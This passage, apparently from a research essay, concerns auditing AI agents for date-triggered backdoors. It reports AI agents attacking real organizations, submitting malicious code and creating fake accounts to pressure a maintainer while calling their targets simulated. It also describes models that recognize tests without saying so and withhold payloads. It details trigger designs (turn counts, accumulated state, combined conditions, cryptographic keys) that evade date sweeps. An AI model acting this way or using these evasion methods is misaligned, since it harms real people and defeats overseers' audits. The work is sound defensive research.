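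A trigger with both a low firing rate and a narrow window takes far more runs to detect than a trigger with only one of these. Detecting a threshold trigger with $q = 0.01$ takes 459 runs on one date, while a single-day trigger with the same rate takes 459 runs on each of 3,650 dates, or almost 1.7 million in total.

### Why so many dates produce false alarms

These totals assume that the payload is something the agent does only when triggered. A single upload of passwords to a stranger is worth investigating without a statistical test. But an auditor might also look for subtler changes, such as more refusals, shorter answers or more bugs in the code. These vary between runs even when the date stays the same, so the auditor needs a statistical test to decide whether behavior on a given date differs from the baseline.

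The usual 5% level means that, when a date has no effect at all, the test still reports one 5% of the time. Over ten years of single days, that gives:

$$3650 \times 0.05 \approx 180 \text{ false alarms}$$

One real trigger day would be hard to tell apart from about 180 false alarms. The auditor can lower the significance level by dividing 5% by the number of dates (the Bonferroni correction). This gives about 0.0014% per date and keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole sweep at or below 5%.

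The other remedy, step 6, is to retest the 180 or so dates on new tasks. Still at the 5% level, a second round would leave about nine dates, and a third would usually leave none. A real effect would survive each round if the auditor used enough runs. This takes far fewer runs than testing every date three times, since the later rounds cover only the dates that stood out.

With either remedy, a subtle single-day effect still takes many runs to find. Suppose a coding agent leaves out a security check in 10% of runs on ordinary days and in 15% on its trigger day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 680 runs on the trigger day and as many on the baseline. The Bonferroni correction raises this to about 2,300 runs per date, or more than 8 million for the ten years. If the same effect came from a date threshold, the auditor could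 instead use a few thousand runs to compare one present date with one future date.

### Dates have harmless effects too

Repeating the tests removes chance findings, but not real responses to the date that are unrelated to a backdoor, such as the flipped benchmark answers that Zahran and colleagues measured. More runs make these effects easier to see.

The best-known example is ChatGPT's supposed laziness in December 2023. The developer Rob Lynch, quoted by Willison, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API with two system prompts, one setting the month as May and the other as December. He collected 477 answers for each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, which is the 5% difference that Semafor reported. According to Lynch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in four million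 tries.

According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths aren't normally distributed. The t-test assumes they roughly are. With 477 answers per group, this is probably a minor problem, because averages of that many values tend to be close to normal even when the values themselves aren't.

A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two prompts on one task. A small p-value shows that those prompts led to different lengths, but not that December was the reason, since any two dates might have differed by as much. To test whether models slow down in December, someone would have to compare all twelve months over many tasks and check whether December came last. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came closer by testing accuracy across 2024, and they found no consistently bad days.

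The December effect also looks quite unlike a planted payload. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 within each month, three times the gap between the monthly averages, so many December answers were longer than the average May answer. In the *Sleeper Cell* agent, by contrast, the share of runs with the payload rose from 0.7% to 99.6%.

A larger experiment found substantial date effects. Schultz (2024), in *Profanity Patterns*, asked GPT-3.5 to type a swear word eight times, a request chosen because the model refused it about half the time. The system prompts differed only in the date. In a first test covering seven consecutive days, with 100 runs per date, the model complied with about 30% to about 90% of requests, depending on the date. If the true rate were 50%, chance alone would usually keep the result between 40% and 60%.

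Schultz then ran the request 100 times for every day of 2023, 2024 and 2025, almost 110,000 runs. Schultz averaged the results over 15 days at a time and saw monthly cycles and longer dips. Averaging neighboring days can turn random variation into smooth waves, so the cycles are weaker evidence than the differences between single days. In a further test with two prompts, the dips came in late February or March and around October and November, which does not support a December effect.

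That test also used two date formats, with digits ("2024-07-21") in one prompt and words in the other. Compliance over the year followed very different curves in the two formats, and with digits the model complied almost all the time. At least part of the effect therefore came from the particular characters in the prompt. An auditor can run the same check on a date that stands out. If behavior changes on that date in both formats, the model is probably responding to the date itself. If it changes in only one, the cause could be either a harmless quirk of the text or a backdoor trained on that exact string.

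In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 played a salesman choosing a discount for a customer buying a football. It offered larger discounts in the middle of the month, whether the date was written in digits or words. On one date, 28 May 2024, it gave no percentage and instead produced nonsense that kept repeating the word "may". Testing only the first of each month would have missed this failure. Schultz suspected that the month had caused it, and pointed out that a developer could test 364 days of the year and miss the one that fails.

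### What a reference model can remove

The comparison in step 5 is meant to take out effects like these. Let $f_S(d)$ be the share of the suspect model's runs under date $d$ that show the outcome, $f_R(d)$ the same share for the reference model, and $d_0$ the baseline date. The quantity of interest is:

$$\Delta(d) = \big[f_S(d) - f_S(d_0)\big] - \big[f_R(d) - f_R(d_0)\big]$$

Suppose the suspect agent skips the project's tests in 10% of runs under today's date and 25% under a 2028 date, a rise of 15 percentage points. If the reference model goes from 8% to 21%, a rise of 13 points, then $\Delta$ is $15 - 13 = 2$ points. With 100 runs for each model at each date, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 7 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Both models probably skip tests more often under the 2028 date for the same reason, perhaps because the project looks abandoned by then.

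For the *Sleeper Cell* agent, subtracting the unmodified model's change would make little difference. The agent's payload rate rises by 98.9 points between the earlier years and 2026. The unmodified model made no payload calls in the earlier years, and if it also made none in 2026, $\Delta$ would be 98.9 points.

Subtracting a reference model's results removes only the date effects that both models share. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, date effects had so little in common between models that an unrelated reference model would remove little of the noise and add some of its own. The best reference is the trusted model most closely related to the one being tested, usually the base model it was fine-tuned from. Even then, fine-tuning can change harmless reactions to the date, so a remaining difference is a reason to read the transcripts.

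The auditor also needs a reason to trust the reference model. If the backdoor entered the base model before fine-tuning, both models have it, and subtracting the reference model's results would cancel the payload along with the harmless effects. If the tested model uploads passwords, that should therefore count as a finding even when the reference model does the same.

### Sweeps without a known trigger

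Neither of the two backdoored agents has been tested by auditors who didn't know its trigger date, which is the test that matters most for an audit. Pallakonda and colleagues knew that 2026 was the trigger year, and the Qwen adapter's developer knew the day. Their firing rates measure how often the backdoor fires once an auditor has reached the right date, but not how easily an auditor would find that date. A web search in early December 2026 found no published experiment in which auditors swept dates across a backdoored agent without knowing its trigger. The estimates of dates and runs given here are calculated from firing rates, and nobody seems to have checked them with such an experiment.

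Schultz's experiment comes closest to such a sweep. It covered three years day by day, and no one had told the model to treat any date differently. But the model, GPT-3.5, was answering single questions without tools. It also had no known backdoor for the sweep to find, so the experiment is better evidence about false alarms than about detection.

Testers may also have to search for a backdoor without knowing whether it involves dates. In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 to anyone who could find a trigger hidden in one of seven small open models. Five of the others were decoys, and the last had an openly disclosed trigger. The organizers reported that every open-source scanner they had tried rated all seven models clean, and that several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. They committed to the answer in advance and promised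 to publish it on a fixed day.

A date sweep could be tested in much the same way. One team would build a set of agents, some clean and the rest with a backdoor triggered by a threshold date, a one-month window or a single day, and would keep secret which were which. The team should fine-tune every agent, including the clean ones, on the same ordinary tasks, so that fine-tuning alone doesn't reveal which agents have backdoors. A second team would get the agents, a clean base model and a fixed number of runs. Its score would have to count the clean agents it wrongly flagged as well as the triggers it found, because a team that flagged every date with unusual behavior would find most of the triggers but also flag nearly every clean agent.

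## When the model notices that the date is false

A model can read a simulated date correctly without accepting it as the real date. Andon Labs' *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* describes a case from September 2025. The company tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, and it had set one simulation in August 2026. OpenAI's API also inserted the real date, so GPT-5 mini received both. The model's reasoning included the conflict between 10 August 2026 and its system date of 17 September 2025, along with the option of asking the user whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026".

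The model then began to question other parts of the setting. It wrote that the simulation was simplified, because suppliers would accept bank details by email and deliver the goods, and that the simulation would deduct a $2 daily fee. Andon Labs published individual traces but did not report how often this happened.

### How suspicion can hide a trigger

In a date sweep, a false date can satisfy the trigger's condition but also make the model suspect a test. A scheming model might read "2028", conclude that an auditor wrote it, and withhold the payload. The sweep would then give the same clean result as it would for an agent with no trigger.

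Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test and holds back. If the payload would otherwise appear at rate $q$, the auditor sees it at this rate:

$$q_{\text{seen}} = q\,(1-s)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.95$, the payload appears in 4.5% of runs. The auditor then needs about 100 runs under that date, instead of two, to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%. If $s$ is 1, the payload never appears, however many runs the auditor does.

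Suspicion probably matters less when the model has a simple planted trigger. The *SilentCall* agent's training, for example, gave it no obvious reason to learn to be cautious about tests. Suspicion is a more serious problem with a model that reasons about its situation before acting.

Harmful output can also disappear for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Zahran and colleagues tested 786 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. All of them worked on Llama-3.2-3B when the system prompt gave the date as 26 April 2026. Under each of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 68% to 85% still worked. More than half failed under at least one of the eight dates, but 2.5% failed under all of them. If a suspicious action appears under one date but not another, the auditor should try several nearby dates before concluding that the model held back.

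### Proposed remedies

In the discussion below the Andon Labs post, an OpenAI employee suggested an API setting to override the inserted date, and Andon Labs welcomed the idea. The employee promised to look at it seriously but worried that many small options would make the API confusing. Andon Labs asked again and was told that the API team mostly favored the change but had higher priorities.

Another suggestion was to rewrite the simulation so that it takes place today. Andon Labs objected that this would prevent it from repeating the same test on later models. It also wouldn't work for a date sweep, which has to use other dates. Andon Labs preferred a fixed date in the future, so that newer models would not know about events after it. But models' training data eventually catches up with a fixed date. August 2026 was eleven months away when the company ran its test, and several current models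 have training data up to June 2026.

One participant raised the harder problem that a model could treat missing or inconsistent internet access as a sign of a test. A model still in testing can predict that a deployed AI with internet access could easily find out the date, and nobody in 2025 could write a convincing internet for 2026. This is less of a problem for agents that normally run offline.

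### When the true date looks false

Some models reject the real date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as saying that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologized once it could look up current information.

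Search access doesn't always convince a model that the date is real. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War and got the right answer, but in its reasoning, the model had treated news from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president, it treated the search results as almost certainly simulated and the prompt's correct date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The user found the final answers nearly always reasonable, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed the disbelief.

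Disbelief about the date can also affect the model's work. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes converting a website with Google's coding tool when Gemini offered to add references. Every link it added was invented, and the model explained that it took 2026 to be in the future. Google's ordinary Gemini chat service gave the same user several good, current links.

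To study where this disbelief comes from, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind wrote 800 prompts with instructions to summarize documents dated 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed the disbelief after supervised fine-tuning, while the open model Olmo 3 did not. The researchers then trained the version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, varying only the source of the answers. The disbelief appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's own training data or from two other companies' models, GLM and Kimi.

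An early training cutoff therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the starting model was the same each time. The confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers in the training data. Gemini's answers to prompts that mention dates, a small fraction of the total, were enough to pass it on even when the rest of the data came from Olmo. Replacing just those answers with Olmo's prevented it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because milder versions of the behavior elsewhere in the data were enough to teach it. A developer who wants a model to accept new dates may have to add better examples as well as remove bad ones.

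Date disbelief also appears in models other than Gemini. A reader who tried a few open models found it in Google's Gemma models, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen. Zahran and colleagues found a version of it in Llama when they searched for the dates that changed the models' output the most. A date in the year 3846 cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark by 36.5 percentage points. The Llama models often refused to answer, citing the conflict between that year and the December 2023 knowledge cutoff in their prompt. With the dates from this search, refusals made up 61% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers that went from right to wrong on two benchmarks. Changing the stated cutoff restored much of the lost accuracy.

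No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so a small change of date may avoid these refusals. An auditor should still count refusals separately from clean runs, because an agent that refuses the task when the date looks wrong has no chance to produce the payload.

### Measuring suspicion

A model's recognition that it is being tested is usually called evaluation awareness. Stated awareness, which the model mentions in its reasoning or reply, is easier to count than unstated awareness. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% while the company trained its o3 model on capability tasks, even though that training included no alignment tests.

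When a model later states less often that it is being tested, the change is hard to interpret. In one test that gave the model a reason to falsify logs, OpenAI tracked how often it reasoned about graders or hidden oversight. Between a late stage of capability training and release, that rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

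The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured both kinds. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the users and invented the results of tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its reasoning.

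The institute also showed models two transcripts, one from its simulation and one from its staff's real use of the coding agent Claude Code, and asked which was the evaluation. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models identified the sabotage scenarios as evaluations far more easily, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as unrealistic tool results.

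A false date is part of the environment, which careful simulation can make more realistic. The price-rounding task described earlier also suits a date sweep because nothing in the task itself suggests a test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they note that a model might have been waiting for a trigger they did not test.

Newer models seem better at telling simulated settings from real ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave each model pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, although during the audits it had rarely mentioned being tested. Its reasoning was not always readable, which may partly explain why so few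 mentions were found.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then tried to make the audits more convincing. Before each step, the simulator drafted what to show the tested model, a second copy of that model criticized whatever looked fake, and the simulator revised the draft. The copy picked the most realistic version. With four drafts and two rounds of revision each, the share of pairs in which the audit looked more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

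The other technique was to run the model inside a real agent harness, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. In coding tasks, this raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining both techniques gave the best result for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

An auditor could use the same kind of critic to find out what makes a simulated 2028 unconvincing, though Ahlqvist and colleagues did not try this with dates. The revisions also made the audits drift from their intended scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. In a date sweep, the auditor would have to rule out changes to the date and the records that support it, or the critic might have them removed.

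### Suspicion that the model does not mention

The gap between how often models recognize a test and how often they mention it may be growing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When the institute asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the test settings and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

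Asking the model afterward does not reveal what it recognized during the run, because the question may suggest the idea. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to leave a visible mark. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the section sign in its reasoning.

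The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to real user requests. On a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5% by default and 94.3% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. A system prompt denying that it was an evaluation kept the rate below 1% on every set where the researchers tried it. Statements about testing in the prompt therefore strongly affect how often the sign appears, but it rarely appears when a harmful request is the only cue.

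The researchers then tested whether three kinds of interpretability method could predict the sign from the model's internal activations. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set, all three were close to guessing. Auditors cannot yet rely on such methods to tell whether an agent silently suspects that the date is false.

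None of these experiments measured whether a false date alone makes a model suspicious. Souly and colleagues varied the tasks and the simulation, Ahlqvist and colleagues revised whole audits, and Donnelly and colleagues changed direct statements about testing. Zahran and colleagues changed only the date, as did Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but neither group measured suspicion. The Andon Labs traces remain the most direct evidence that a false date can cause suspicion, but they don't show how often it does.

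Donnelly and colleagues' model could help fill this gap. A researcher could change only the date in each prompt and count how often the section sign appears. The experiment would have to use questions instead of agent tasks, because in one set of agent tasks the sign appeared in only 6.3% of runs even when the system prompt described the tasks as an evaluation.

### When a model wrongly believes it is in a test

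Incidents in 2026 count against the idea that models would behave well more often if they suspected tests too often. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, as Anthropic explained in September.

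Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. In its reasoning, it described the people it was attacking as simulated.

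Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much that belief mattered. They restarted the run just before the attack, with simulated tools, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

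Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model called the targets simulated partly to justify continuing, a form of motivated reasoning. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. An agent's answer to a direct question about the setting is therefore a poor guide to how it will act there.

Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. So in a date sweep, a model that suspects an alignment test may hold back, which could hide a trigger. It may also act recklessly if it thinks nothing around it is real, and that could be mistaken for a trigger.

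### Separating the date from suspicion

An auditor can try to separate these effects by running the same task with the same tools in four conditions, which combine a true or changed date with a realistic or artificial scenario. A realistic scenario might reuse the emails and files of a real project, while an artificial one has placeholder names and suppliers who reply instantly. For each condition, the auditor also estimates how often the model suspects a test.

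The table shows invented results for three agents. The first row gives the share of runs in which each agent suspects a test, and the other rows give the share of runs with an unrequested upload.

| | True date, realistic | Changed date, realistic | True date, artificial | Changed date, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Agent A: has a date trigger and ignores suspicion | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
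| Agent B: has a date trigger but holds back when suspicious | 0% | 54% | 0% | 9% |
| Agent C: has no trigger but is reckless when suspicious | 3% | 12% | 21% | 27% |

Agent A is easy to detect in either scenario. But an auditor who used only the artificial scenario would see the upload rate rise by 9 percentage points for Agent B and 6 points for Agent C when the date changes. With 200 runs per combination, the standard errors of these increases are about 2 and 4 points, so the two agents look alike even though only B has a trigger. In the realistic scenario, the rate rises by 54 points for B and 9 points for C.

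The 9-point rise for Agent C still needs an explanation, and the true-date results provide one. Under the true date, moving from the realistic to the artificial scenario raises suspicion by 60 points and uploads by 18, or 0.3 points of uploads for each point of suspicion. In the realistic scenario, the false date raises suspicion by 30 points, which predicts a rise in uploads of:

$$0.3 \times 30 = 9 \text{ points}$$

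This is the whole observed rise, so the date has no effect on Agent C beyond the suspicion it causes. Agent B never uploads anything under the true date, however suspicious it is, so suspicion alone cannot explain its 54-point rise.

The auditor can also estimate what Agent B would do when 2028 really arrives. In the realistic scenario, $0.54 = q\,(1 - 0.4)$, so $q = 0.9$. In 2028 the date will be true, so suspicion might be back at 10%. The payload should then appear in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of runs, well above the 54% in the sweep.

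This estimate depends on measuring suspicion correctly. Suppose the auditor counted only stated suspicion, and the agent mentioned its suspicion half the time. The auditor would record 20% and 45% for the two changed-date combinations, instead of 40% and 90%. The realistic scenario would then give $q = 0.54/0.80$, or 68%, and the artificial one $q = 0.09/0.55$, or 16%. The auditor could tell from such a large disagreement that either the suspicion figures or the assumption that the agent holds back whenever it is suspicious must be wrong.

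Asking the model for the year would not measure suspicion either. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the stated year shifts easily while other signs of the model's sense of time do not. It would be better to read the model's reasoning and also question a copy of each finished run, treating the results as rough lower and upper estimates of suspicion, respectively. A model that doubts the true date, as Gemini 3 Pro did, might show high suspicion even in the first column.

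The realistic and artificial versions also differ in wording, which can change behavior by itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed one Llama model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did. The auditor should therefore word each scenario in several ways, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one choice of words.

The design fails if the model suspects a test whenever the date is false. Agent B would then upload nothing in any of the four combinations, just like an agent with no trigger. If the suspicion estimates for both changed-date combinations are close to 100%, the auditor should report the sweep as uninformative, not clean.

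## Triggers that changing the date does not set off

An agent can fully accept a false date and still pass the sweep if its trigger depends on something besides the date. Matsuoka lists other triggers that researchers have demonstrated or consider plausible, including the language or organization involved, the content of an email or web page, the tools available, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testers can't try them all, because the possibilities multiply and depend on the system around the model.

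### Elapsed time and accumulated history

Every run in the sweep described earlier starts from the user's first message, so the agent has almost no history. A trigger that needs history will not fire, whatever the date. The 30-minute wait in the Kama Sutra malware is a simple example of such a trigger.

A language model's trigger can count events instead of minutes. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) built chat models that behaved normally for eight replies and gave the attacker's chosen response from the ninth onward, 98.1% of the time. The rate was 91.7% on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue. An auditor who gave such a model one short task under each of 3,650 dates would miss this behavior, because each conversation would end before the ninth reply.

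History can also build up across separate conversations. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, fine-tuned six small open models to promote an invented cryptocurrency only after eight signs of financial trouble had come up, such as a lawsuit or a missed payroll. The models promoted it in 90 to 98% of cases once all eight signs had appeared, and in less than 2% before that. They had no memory file and kept track of the signs through text that they had written earlier and later read again, as happens when a user asks for changes to an old document.

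The prototype in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* is a text classifier that counts how often its trigger has appeared. It stores the count in a component that the attacker adds to the model, not in the trained weights, so an auditor might find that component by comparing the model's structure with the published design.

The best way to address all of these is to replay longer histories. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes two ways agents carry on from one session to the next. The harness adds a memory file to the system prompt of every new session, and a timer wakes the agent at fixed intervals, by default every 30 minutes. At that rate, an agent runs 4,320 sessions in 90 days. If each takes ten seconds, an auditor can replay them all in 12 hours by moving the clock forward between sessions.

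The suspect agent should write this history itself, because a memory file from a clean agent would lack any notes that the trigger depends on. Salem and colleagues suggest replacing the agent's earlier text with another model's to see whether its behavior changes. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, recommend following data across sessions, including how stored information affects later actions. An upload in session 40 may make sense only to someone who knows what the agent saved in session 12.

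### Several facts at once

Researchers have also shown that a trigger in a language model can require several conditions at once. When Lu and colleagues required both that the user's message contain a particular string and that the reply be the ninth, the triggers still fired in about 96 to 99% of the cases where both conditions held. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used triggers with up to ten strings, all of which had to appear. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) are closer to what an agent sees at work. Each depends on one of the user's location (Reykjavik, for example), network address or language. An attacker could combine any of these conditions with a date.

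An auditor might then test the right date with the wrong location and see a normal run. Suppose the trigger combines a date with $m$ independent conditions, each of which has $k$ possible values. A blind search over $D$ dates has to cover this many settings:

$$D \times k^m$$

Three conditions with ten values each give $10^3 = 1{,}000$ settings per date. With two runs per setting, the sweep of 120 monthly dates grows from 240 runs to 240,000. At ten minutes per run, that takes between five and six days on 300 machines. Testing every day for ten years would take 7.3 million runs, or more than five months on the same machines. A fourth condition with ten values would make either sweep ten times as long.

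Ten values may be far too few. One of the network triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* covers a block of 65,536 addresses, and IPv4 contains 65,536 such blocks.

A company auditing an agent for its own use can avoid most of this search. If it has two offices, one network and two working languages, it only has to test four combinations per date. A trigger that needs a user in Reykjavik can't harm the company unless it has a user there. The developer of a public model can't narrow the search this way, because its customers are everywhere.

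Varying several conditions at once also helps. Suppose a test has four fields with three values each, which makes 81 settings. Changing one field at a time from a baseline takes nine settings but never puts two changed values in the same run. Nine settings can instead be chosen to include every pair of values from any two fields. If the trigger depends on the date and two of the fields, those nine are enough for each date. If it depends on the date and three of the fields, the auditor has to try at least 27 for each date.

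An auditor with the model's weights may be able to narrow the search for triggers. Kaneko used an existing tool to propose inputs likely to set off the backdoor, checked how the model responded to them, and trained a second model on the results to reproduce the trigger rule. For triggers of one or two strings, this needed no more examples than training on correctly labeled data. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool searched for inputs that produced a known payload, but an auditor usually doesn't know the payload.

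### Agreement between time sources

A trigger could require several independent sources to give the same date. The malware EvilBunny did something close to this by comparing several clocks. In language models, such a trigger is possible only in principle.

If a trigger required every date the agent sees to agree, any small mistake in the simulation could make the audit miss it. Suppose the auditor has nine channels to change and a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all nine right is $0.95^9$, or about 63%. In the other 37% of audits, at least one leftover date keeps the trigger off. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because every run contains the same leftover date.

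An auditor can respond by imitating the outside sources too, as Crandall and colleagues did with the time servers that Sober.X checked. An agent learns the time from what it reads, so an auditor who controls everything it reads can make all the sources show the same date. If the platform inserts a date that the auditor can't remove, the auditor can't test for this kind of trigger.

Date sources also disagree in real deployments, which makes this trigger unreliable for the attacker. In Bogotá, the local date and the UTC date differ for the last five hours of every day, so a trigger that requires them to match would not fire during those hours for an agent that receives both. The trigger would also fail wherever a required source was missing.

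### Events that nobody can know yet

Some triggers may depend on events in the world. The Llama 2 model that printed a hostile phrase in response to later headlines had a broad trigger of this kind, but its makers already had access to those headlines. A trigger could in principle depend on a particular event that happens after the audit.

The attacker doesn't know the future either, so weights fixed in 2026 can't contain the result of a 2028 election. The attacker has to choose a description that some later event will fit, such as "the company has announced a merger", and the auditor can invent a merger that fits it too. If the trigger depends on which of six plausible candidates wins an election, the auditor can write a set of headlines for each winner and test all six.

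This works less well when the description is narrow, because the auditor has to guess the details. It may also fail if the model responds to the amount of consistent detail in real news, or if it picks up signs of a test.

The remaining option is to repeat the audit after release, using real emails, real news and the agent's real memory. Salem and colleagues recommend this for triggers that accumulate, because testers probably can't reach the necessary state before deployment. However, repeated audits find the behavior late. If audits are monthly, a triggering event happens on average about 15 days before the next audit. That may be soon enough to catch an agent that has started to write worse code, but by then the invoice agent would already have sent out the suppliers' bank details.

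### Secret countdowns

Crandall and colleagues asked whether a program could use cryptography to protect its countdown to a date from analysis. They pointed to an existing idea, the cryptocounter, which a program can increase while its value stays encrypted. An analyst inspecting it wouldn't know how close the count was to its end.

But the analyst may not need to know this, because if the program adds one to the counter every second, the analyst can make it add one much more often. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so at a million additions a second the countdown would finish in under eight seconds. Some cryptocounters also accept additions larger than one, which would let the analyst divide the search among several processors.

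An attacker might instead make each step of the countdown require a lot of computation, so that nobody can skip ahead. The countdown's length then depends on the speed of the machine, and the attacker has to set it for the slowest machine the malware might run on. A countdown that takes 90 days on that machine takes nine days on an analyst's machine that is ten times faster. Crandall and colleagues regard the general problem as open unless the program can rely on a trusted outside party.

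Secret countdowns are a concern from malware, and for language models they are only a possibility in principle. An ordinary agent's weights don't change between sessions, so it would have to keep the count in its memory, its files or its earlier text. An auditor can copy all of these and run the next sessions immediately, even without understanding their contents. This doesn't help if the agent is waiting for something that only an outsider can provide.

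### A value that someone supplies later

The simplest such value is a secret phrase. The "Quartz ledger:" trigger described earlier shows that language models can learn this kind of condition. A date sweep can't find the phrase because no date makes it appear. A value with $b$ unpredictable bits has $2^b$ equally likely possibilities, and a blind search needs about half that many attempts on average. The table gives the time to try every possibility at a thousand runs per second, which is far faster than anyone could test a real agent.

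| What the auditor has to guess | Possibilities | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day in ten years | About 3,650 | 12 | Under 4 seconds |
| Two words from a list of 10,000 | 100 million | 27 | 28 hours |
| A random 40-bit value | 1.1 trillion | 40 | 35 years |
| A random 128-bit key | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 128 | About $10^{28}$ years |

A date is easier to guess than the other triggers, which is why a date sweep is feasible. Requiring a date in addition to a 128-bit key makes the trigger barely harder to find, because searching for the key alone is already infeasible.

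This protection has a drawback for the attacker, because someone has to put the value into an email, a web page or another text that the agent reads after it has gone into use. Matsuoka notes that this person need not be the one who planted the backdoor. The defender can also look for the value in those texts, although a random value may resemble an ordinary reference number.

Since guessing the trigger is hopeless, the best defense is to limit what the agent can do. The invoice agent needs to reach the payment system and perhaps the suppliers' mail servers. If a separate program blocks every other address, the command that copies bank details to an outsider fails, whatever triggered it. Matsuoka gives similar examples: a model on an isolated machine can't send anything out, and an agent without permission to change protected data can't delete it. The limits have to be outside the model,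 and backups need separate credentials, so that a compromised agent can't remove either.

These limits also protect against every other trigger in this section, because they work even if nobody finds the trigger. They can't stop a payload that uses only the permissions the job requires. For example, the invoice agent could still pay a false invoice from an approved supplier.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

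Cryptography can hide the existence of a backdoor as well as the value that triggers it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

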